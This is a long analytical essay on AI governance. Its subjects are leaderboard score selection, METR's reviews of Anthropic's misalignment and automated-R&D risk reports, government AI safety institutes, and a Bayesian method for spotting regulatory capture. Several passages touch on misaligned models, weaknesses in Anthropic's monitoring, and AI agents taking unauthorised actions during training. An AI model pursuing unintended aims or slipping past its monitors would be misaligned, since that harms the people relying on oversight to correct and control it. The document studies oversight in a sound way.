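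*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Chatbot Arena had let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then tested their own private variants on the real site and again found large gains.

When a company tests several models and reports only the best score, some of the gain is luck. If it tests ten identical models, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, which is only 15 points when the standard error is 10. A gain near 100 points requires either very uncertain scores or real differences between the models, and in the second case the best model may deserve a higher score. Readers are still misled if they do not know how many models the company tested, or if the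 company releases a different one.

In April 2025, Meta advertised the score of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which ranked second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by user votes. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, while the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that this one had been tuned to please voters.

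The operators disputed the study's analysis and argued that a company does not treat its rivals unfairly by choosing to submit more models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Others can repeat their experiments, so this conflict of interest matters less than it would if their findings rested on private evidence.

A developer could send ten versions of a filter to an evaluator and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the evaluator should log each test before it starts and publish the total number of tests. An inspector who finds a single excellent score should ask how many other scores the developer obtained.

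### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews show how much an outside evaluator can say when the company controls the evidence. Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

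The three METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's suggestions led them to change some wording and improve a method, but not to change any of their conclusions.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of monitoring failures could help an attacker.

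An inspector could distinguish caution from selective disclosure over a series of reviews, but not from a single case. After each review, the evaluator could state whether each withheld item would have made the company look better, worse or neither, without revealing its content. If nine out of ten would have made the company look worse, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The inspector would then have to ask whether the unflattering facts really were more dangerous to publish.

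METR's work on another risk, AI speeding up AI research, has produced more open disagreement. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining how the two versions differed. Other evaluators should adopt this practice, because it lets outsiders see what changed after the company responded.

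In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then METR had much deeper access, including extensive non-public data. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's companion assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The table lets readers see where the gaps are, but without the evidence they cannot judge which interpretation is right.

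### Evaluator access at the end of 2026

METR's reviewers wrote the October review under Anthropic's old terms, although the company had announced new ones five days before the review came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls within them. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

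These terms do not obviously match those of the November assessment, in which METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". An older agreement may have covered that assessment, or the categories may be broader than the published examples suggest. An inspector should ask for the contract that applied to each report, because a company's general announcement may not describe its terms.

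Other developers have kept more control over what evaluators publish. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no reason to treat the report differently from METR's others.

Anthropic had first promised such access in September. At the time, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would still be too weak, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

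METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It states that it has not accepted funding from them and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. METR also has indirect financial ties to the companies. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. Another funder it lists is the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs a research fund with money from Anthropic and OpenAI. An inspector should find out whether any of the companies' money reached METR.

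Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions. Whether it is operationally independent is less clear, since its embedded team needs Anthropic's laptops, offices and permission to do the work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

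METR's published criticism is evidence against simple favouritism, because an evaluator afraid of losing access would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". Yet in both October and November, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion that risk was low. That conclusion may well be correct, but to test METR's judgment for bias, a second evaluator with the same access would have to reach its own view before reading METR's.

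Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Accenture would be an awkward choice for the second opinion because it and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture may separate its evaluators from its sales staff, but it could still lose far more than an evaluation fee if its relationship with Anthropic worsened.

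METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An inspector could use it to check whether METR treated similar weaknesses equally seriously at all four companies, and whether its treatment of Anthropic changed after METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. The comparison should account for differences in access, since an evaluator who sees more will usually find more faults.

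Making evaluators more independent would not settle how to measure the risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) against using words like "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for telling whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it. Gujarat's colleges could show that an auditor was wrong because everyone agreed on how to measure smoke. Until AI evaluators have methods that are as widely agreed on, two honest evaluators may disagree, and an inspector will need to read their evidence to find out why.

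## Monitoring the budget, powers and publications of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute lets a government test models with its own staff instead of relying on evaluators whom a developer chooses to admit. But an institute can lose its funding, its director or its permission to publish without any change in the law. An investigator who watches only legislation would miss these losses, so it helps to fill in the same short record for each institute every quarter.

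### What to record each quarter

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Budget | The amount and its source, keeping regular funding apart from loans, fees and company contributions |
| Legal powers | What the institute can order a company or another agency to do |
| Access to models | Whether it rests on a law or on the company's goodwill, and how either side can end it |
| Tests before release | The model, the dates of access and release, and whether the institute could switch off the safety filters |
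| Publications | Whose models each report covers, which risks, and how long after the test it appeared |
| Leadership | Days without a permanent head, and why each head left |
| Name and mission | The exact wording before and after each change |

The investigator should also keep dated copies of the institute's web pages. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, details of three companies' agreements with the US testing centre now called CAISSI.

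*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) article of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer had put the centre's funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for the centre was higher because it included a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the gap did not widen between July and November. On either count, the centre's yearly funding is roughly what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

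### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Companies shared their models voluntarily, and in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models before their release.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, though he indicated that the centre would not abandon safety. Its current mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point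 of contact in the federal government. It tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The testing can conflict with the advocacy, because a report exposing a serious weakness in an American model would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

The centre still had good access to models. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, although no law required them to.

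Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director and dropped him within days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a different account from The Washington Post, in which the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

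His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, AP reported that the centre still had no permanent head. The director of NIST was running both the centre and his own agency.

Meanwhile, other agencies were taking over part of the centre's role. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, according to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) to the White House. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and that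 developers submit those models voluntarily. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government may therefore be testing models more than before, even if the public learns less about the results.

By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This second renaming is probably less important than the first, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios,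 the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

Two former government officials told AP in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that the centre could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both sides could be right, since a president may be more willing to fund an office he controls.

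### Which reports stopped

Gizmodo reports that administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect. They were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. AP's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

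The centre nevertheless published assessments of three Chinese models over the next few months. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. The third assessment, of GLM-5.3, came out on 17 September, according to Anthropic's analysis of that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

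The centre also continued to issue guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents take unauthorised actions during training or testing. In late November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

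The public lacks an assessment of an American model. The centre's recent reports use American models mainly for comparison. In its tests of Kimi K3, for example, the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do but not whether their safeguards would have stopped them.

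This gap seems to predate the June instruction. NIST's news list for the centre identifies no assessment of an American model after the joint tests of 2024. The instruction may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, or it may have made little difference that the public would have noticed. To find out, an investigator could ask for the titles and completion dates of the unpublished reports, which would reveal much less than the reports themselves.

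Counting reports would also not have revealed a change in what they covered. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though it was supposed to do so "as appropriate" under the administration's AI plan. AP dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd had already asked the White House in June to let the centre publish where possible.

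### The British institute on the same list

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISSI, but its legal position is similar.

| Item | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a two-year loan of $10 million | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year; companies also contribute to one of its research funds |
| Powers over companies | None | None |
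| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Recent model reports | Chinese models | Chinese and American models |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | An interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Changes of name | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 |

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the mission, but the institute continued to test frontier models and publish results. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in evaluation (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026). In December it announced that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on a company's network (AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity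 test*, 2026). Dropping the word "safety" is therefore a weak warning sign unless the institute's work changes too.

Developers' documents are another measure of an institute's output. Transformer found that OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's documents on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has personal and financial ties to Anthropic, but anyone can check the documents. The American centre may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not credit or could not disclose.

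The British institute is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts such links as a source of influence. The American centre's new reporting line is therefore not proof that it has lost its independence. A more useful test is whether either body can publish a result that its government or a major developer dislikes.

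The December announcement is only a modest test of this. A model that completes a difficult attack may be dangerous, but the result is also good publicity for its abilities, so OpenAI had less reason to object than it would to a report that its safeguards had failed. The institute has no legal right to access a company's models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. After the institute reports that a company's safeguards failed, the investigator should check whether the company gives the institute the same access to its next model.

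### Capture, political control or neglect

Critics often give several reasons at once for the weakening of an institute. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the gutting of agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests. All three causes may be real, but each would leave different evidence.

If industry capture caused a change at an institute, there should be a company request that predates it. If political control caused it, there should be instructions from the president's appointees, dismissals over loyalty or past associations, and some decisions that hurt large companies. Neglect requires no instructions, but posts would stay empty, reports on every subject would come late, and other small agencies would probably have the same problems.

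The centre and its British partner published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. The centre could clearly work fast when it had permission, so neglect does not explain the missing reports. Officials reportedly ordered the pause, and one of them, Cairncross, was among those Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre.

Much of the rest of the record is consistent with political control. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns because of his former employer. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its two newest models and keep foreign nationals from using them, and the company disabled access to both (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government controlled by the AI industry would be unlikely to take these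 measures.

The leading companies had not publicly asked for a weaker centre either. About a week before news of the publishing pause broke, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre, and AP reports that the company wanted policymakers to give it more money and support. This is weak evidence against capture, because a company gives up nothing by stating its support publicly. OpenAI had also asked for federal rules that would override state laws, and a stronger federal centre would make that request easier to defend. A draft bill in Congress included both $100 million for the centre and a provision to pre-empt state law.

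The strongest argument for capture concerns the White House rather than the centre. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as a contest among people with access to the president, including the investor David Sacks, several business leaders and officials pressing for terms friendlier to industry. A company with influence there would not need to lobby the centre, and a competitor could gain from restrictions on Anthropic. The lack of published reports on American models also helps every American developer. But a government preoccupied with competition from China might make the same choices about which reports to publish, so this pattern could result from either capture or political control.

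Neglect explains the centre's budget better than industry capture does. Congress has given the centre little money, and Transformer reports that a House spending ceiling prevented a committee from authorising more than $20 million. In June the committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Transformer's account of the bill does not suggest that companies would have to follow the centre's advice.

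The public record therefore supports political control as the main reason for the changes in leadership and publication, and neglect as a reason for the small budget. It does not establish industry capture. A dated request from a company to stop the reports, or evidence that companies could edit the centre's findings before officials saw them, would change that assessment. The investigator can also test whether security explains the secrecy. Publishing a short description of a weakness should carry much less risk once the developer has repaired it. If the government still withheld such descriptions for American models while publishing them for Chinese ones, security would be a less convincing explanation.

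### When industry pays the regulator

Congress could get around its own spending limits by charging AI companies for tests. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees to review their products. These fees now fund nearly half of the agency's budget and a larger share of its spending on human drugs.

A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, so the fee does not buy an approval. The industry gains influence by negotiating the terms attached to the fees. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the companies. Under the main goals, the FDA commits to deciding most standard applications within about ten months and most urgent ones within six. It can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, but a reviewer who is short of time may find approval easier to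 defend than another delay.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) looked for the effects of FDA review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 27.8.

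FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and disputed the link to safety problems. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and another group again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the rush had cut short final deliberations. The pattern could also arise because doubtful drugs take longer to review, but if that were the only cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as prone to safety problems as those approved just before it.

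Faster reviews also helped patients who were waiting for good drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the fee laws had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to market sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, so the net gain by these estimates was at least about 84,000 years. If the deadlines did reflect industry influence, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms.

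The deadlines seem to have caused the harm that Carpenter and his colleagues found, so an AI institute could have the same problem even if it charges no fees. Under the executive order of June 2026, companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release; an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. An investigator should record how many days each test took and whether testers asked for more time. With enough cases, the investigator could compare later safety incidents between models whose tests ended just before release and models whose testers had time to spare.

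## Combining warning signs into a decision to act

Researchers could link the FDA's deadlines to unsafe drugs only after patients had taken the drugs. Anyone overseeing AI safety standards has to act sooner, and on weaker evidence. Carpenter complained in ProMarket that society has never settled on the red flags that identify capture. He suggested that an executive order could set clear criteria, and that agencies might behave better if someone scored their decisions on a capture "index". Without such an index, investigators have to choose their own warning signs and decide how much weight to give each.

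### Ten warning signs

Some of the earliest signs appear inside the regulator, before it has proposed anything. Hempling (2014), who advised US utility regulators, writes in *Regulatory Capture* that, in his experience, a captured agency spends its time on companies' petitions, lets the companies frame the issues, and puts off its own priorities. He illustrates the effect of framing with a psychology experiment in which people spun a rigged wheel and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those whose wheel stopped on 10 guessed 25% on average, and those whose wheel stopped on 65 guessed 45%. A company that proposes the first figure for a testing threshold might pull officials towards it in the same way.

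Hempling defines capture by the regulator's attitude, regardless of what companies have done. His warning signs can therefore appear at a passive agency that nobody tried to influence. Carpenter and Moss would not call such an agency captured.

The table lists ten signs in the rough order in which an investigator could see them.

| When it appears | Warning sign | Data source | Comparison | Commonest innocent explanation | Study or case |
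|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any proposal | Company requests fill the regulator's agenda | Work plans, calendars | Work the regulator started itself | Legal deadlines for answering requests | Hempling |
| Before any proposal | Companies have nearly all the contact with officials | Meeting logs | Other groups' contacts on the same rule | Officials asked the companies for data | Wagner, Barnes and Peters |
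| When drafting starts | A company supplies the first text or its editor | Drafts, committee records | Drafts with other editors | Nobody else had time to write | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| During consultation | A group changes its position after a company grant | Grant records, public statements | The same group earlier, and similar groups without grants | New research or new leadership | Bertrand and colleagues |
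| At the next draft | Companies win far more of the contested requests | Submissions, successive drafts | Other groups' requests, and clauses nobody mentioned | Companies asked for easier changes | Fan and Yao |
| When a developer hires an evaluator | The developer controls access or publication | Contracts | Terms at other developers | Security or customers' privacy | Duflo and colleagues |
| Within months of a change | A public tester stops reporting on some companies | Publication lists | Its reports on other companies | Security | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) |
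| After dozens of tests | Results bunch just inside a limit | Test results | Independent repeats of a random sample | Developers stop improving once they pass | Duflo and colleagues |
| After an official leaves | The official favoured a future employer | Decisions, job moves | The same official's decisions on other firms | That employer made better requests | Tabakovic and Wollmann |
| Years later | Safety problems cluster in rushed decisions | Incident records | Decisions made with time to spare | Difficult cases take longer | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn |

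The early signs mostly show that companies had an opportunity to influence a rule. The late signs are better evidence that something went wrong, but they appear only after the rule has been in force for years. Government purchasing has the same problem. *From Fishing to Catching* observes that most red-flag tools there analyse data after the event, too late to catch irregularities as they happen, and describes a system in Paraguay that warns officials during a purchase. For AI rules, the success rate on contested requests is probably the best compromise, because an investigator can calculate it while officials can still change the draft.

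### How much each sign should count

Adding up the warning signs would be a mistake. Kenny and Musatova (2010), in *'Red flags of corruption' in world bank projects*, searched the documents of a small sample of water and sanitation contracts for 13 commonly accepted red flags. Almost every contract raised at least one, and the potentially tainted contracts did not raise notably more than the others. Flags seemed to appear together largely by chance. The concentration of contracts among a few suppliers seemed a more promising measure, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

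What matters is how much more often a sign appears with capture than without it. The likelihood ratio expresses this as

P(sign if there is capture) ÷ P(sign if there is no capture)

A sign that appears in 60% of captured rules and 20% of other rules has a likelihood ratio of 3. The investigator should ignore a sign that appears in 90% of both, however suspicious it looks, because its ratio is 1.

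To combine several signs, the investigator starts with a prior, the probability of capture before seeing any of them, and divides it by the probability of no capture to get the odds. The investigator then multiplies those odds by each sign's ratio to get the new odds. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out this method, a form of Bayes' rule, for researchers who want to explain a single event.

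Suppose, in an invented case, that a regulator drops its plan to let evaluators test AI models without their safety filters. The investigator had put the probability of capture at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Three signs then turn up. The new draft repeats wording from a company's paper (ratio 3), officials met that company far more often than anyone else (ratio 2), and a university group that had supported the plan turned against it after receiving a company grant (ratio 1.5). The odds become

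0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25

which is a probability of 69%.

But the wording and the meetings may have the same cause. If officials had asked the company to explain a technical problem, they would have met it often and probably borrowed some of its language. Fairfield and Charman stress that each ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted. Once the investigator knows where the wording came from, frequent meetings with that company are about as likely with capture as without it, so their ratio falls from 2 to about 1. Counting the pair once, at 3, gives

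0.25 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.125

or 53%. Three news stories based on one leaked memo need the same treatment.

Neither result is close to proof. Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The three signs together come to 9.5 decibels if the investigator counts them all separately, and 6.5 if not.

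### Capture compared with what?

"No capture" covers many different situations, and a sign may fit some of them much better than others. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker if the other possible culprit is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

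The investigator should name the rival explanations and work out a likelihood ratio for capture against each one. For example, the US testing centre's lack of public reports on American models counts against neglect, but it is about as likely under political control as under capture, so the ratio for capture against political control is about 1.

### Evidence against capture

An investigator who looks only for signs of capture can never lower their estimate of how likely it is. In ProMarket, Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales proposed a way to find contrary evidence, which they call the screaming test. They argue that a rule that protects consumers should hurt the industry a little, so if the industry does not complain, the rule is either useless or good for the established firms. They would measure complaints by the number of hostile comments, spending on lobbying against the rule, and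 donations to candidates who want to repeal it.

Lancieri and Zingales doubt that firms would stay quiet about a burdensome rule to make it look useless, because too many of them would have to cooperate. Their argument is weaker for frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading companies. A company can also complain loudly about a rule it could easily tolerate, to discourage officials from writing a stricter one. Complaints may also come before capture, if a company lobbies against a draft and succeeds.

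The most useful test is therefore the narrower one of whether officials adopted the final text despite the companies' opposition. Suppose this happens with 20% of captured rules and 50% of others, a ratio of 0.4. If it happened in the invented case, the odds of capture would fall from 1.125 to 0.45, a probability of 31%. The investigator should also check who complained, because objections from small developers and silence from the largest companies would fit entry-barrier capture quite well.

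### Where the numbers could come from

Ideally, researchers would count how often each warning sign appeared in many rules that companies had captured and in many that they had not, but nobody has such a collection for AI. Court rulings on whether an agency departed from its statute might provide a start, but Carpenter notes a lack of systematic studies of how often industry pressure caused the departure.

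For a few signs, other fields provide something close to a measured ratio. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors' smoke readings fell just inside the limit 73% of the time under the old terms and 39% under the new ones, a ratio of about 1.9. However, this ratio compares audit terms and doesn't measure capture itself.

The ratios for AI are judgements, because there are so few AI rules and no agreed examples of capture among them. Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers contain "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics who questioned whether the method is worth the effort, is more optimistic about its value for this kind of research. The method's main benefit here is probably in showing people where they disagree. Two investigators who reach 30% and 70% can compare their ratios and may find that they differ over only one sign.

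Several people should each estimate the two probabilities for every sign before discussing them. At least one should have worked for a developer, since outsiders may not know how often an innocent company shows the same sign. The spread of their estimates is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty.

### Reporting a range

The prior is harder to agree on than the ratios. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, but that strong capture is rare. The prior could therefore be well above 20% for some undue influence and well below 20% for a rule that does more harm than good, so an investigator has to say which of the two they are estimating.

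Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation with several priors, or publishing the ratios and letting readers supply their own. For the invented case, the results are:

| Prior | Three signs counted separately | Related signs counted once | Also counting the companies' opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 19% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 69% | 53% | 31% |
| 40% | 86% | 75% | 55% |

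The last column uses all the evidence, so the investigator should report its range of 9% to 55%. A single figure such as 31% would imply more precision than the evidence supports. The investigator should also explain that most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about the prior. The ratios matter less here, since changing the ratio for the borrowed wording from 3 to 2 or 4 would move the 31% to 23% or 38%.

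### Matching the response to the evidence

An investigator does not need to be sure of capture to ask for a document. How sure one has to be depends on what the response would cost if the suspicion were wrong. Let F be the harm that a response does in a false alarm, and M the harm that it prevents if there really is capture. Acting makes sense when the probability of capture is above

F ÷ (F + M)

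The values below are invented. A real investigator would set them before collecting the evidence, along with the baseline.

| Response | F : M | Act above | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents | 1 : 19 | 5% | Staff time |
| Commission a repeat test | 1 : 4 | 20% | The fee, and some delay |
| Require disclosure of ties or withheld results | 1 : 2 | 33% | Exposure of legitimate secrets |
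| Suspend a conflicted role | 3 : 2 | 60% | Loss of a scarce expert, and damage to a reputation |
| Reopen the rule | 4 : 1 | 80% | Uncertainty, and another chance for companies to weaken it |

In the invented case, mistakenly counting related signs separately would have changed the investigator's recommendation. At 69%, the investigator would have recommended suspending an official, whereas disclosure would have been enough at 53%. After the companies' opposition lowered the estimate to 31%, the investigator would ask for documents and a repeat test, and wait for the results before going further. The documents might show who first suggested dropping the plan, which would probably be more informative than all three signs together.

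Few investigators can take all these steps themselves. A journalist can file a freedom-of-information request but cannot suspend an official, so the later steps usually require persuading a legislature, a court or the regulator's own leaders. A regulator does not need to weigh warning signs before taking officials off the cases of a company they are about to join.

Frequent false alarms do more harm than the table suggests, because the public may stop listening to warnings. A wrong diagnosis can also leave the real problem in place. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which many people considered a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Christopher Carrigan showing that some of the pressure to favour industry had come from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict.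 Keeping oil companies at a distance would not by itself have resolved that conflict.

Missing a real case could be far worse when the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the investigator thought reopening a testing rule would prevent four times as much harm as the table assumes, F and M would be equal and the threshold would drop from 80% to 50%. A large enough M can justify almost anything, so the investigator should count only the additional harm that acting now would prevent, compared with first spending a month on a document request.

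### How monitoring fails

Companies adapt to what monitors count. If a monitor counts meetings, a company can hold fewer and longer ones, and if it looks for results just below a limit, a developer can aim a little lower. Fixing the signs and thresholds in advance stops the investigator from changing them later, but publishing them tells companies what to avoid. The investigator can mostly avoid both problems by leaving them with an outsider, as with the baseline, and publishing them at the end. Random checks also help, because a company that knows someone will repeat a fifth of its tests still doesn't know which ones.

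Influence can also move to channels that nobody records. Lancieri and Zingales point out that regulators know the industry has an information advantage, so interest groups enlist academics, think tanks and others who look neutral to make their case. Moss and Carpenter cite an older example, the historian William Novak's account of how independent commissions reduced the corruption of American legislatures and then came under the influence of the same interests. To detect such a shift, an investigator can start from a changed clause and ask the officials who drafted it whom they heard from, by any route. If a company's logged meetings fall by half but officials still grant as many of its requests, the log is probably missing some of its contacts with them.

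Monitors have their own funders and opinions. Carpenter considers several candidates for monitoring capture and has doubts about all of them. Courts are not well suited to judging whether influence amounts to capture. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have the right investigative tools but may be too busy. Universities increasingly depend on money from companies and governments. Campaign groups do much of the investigative work on AI, and they usually want stricter rules.

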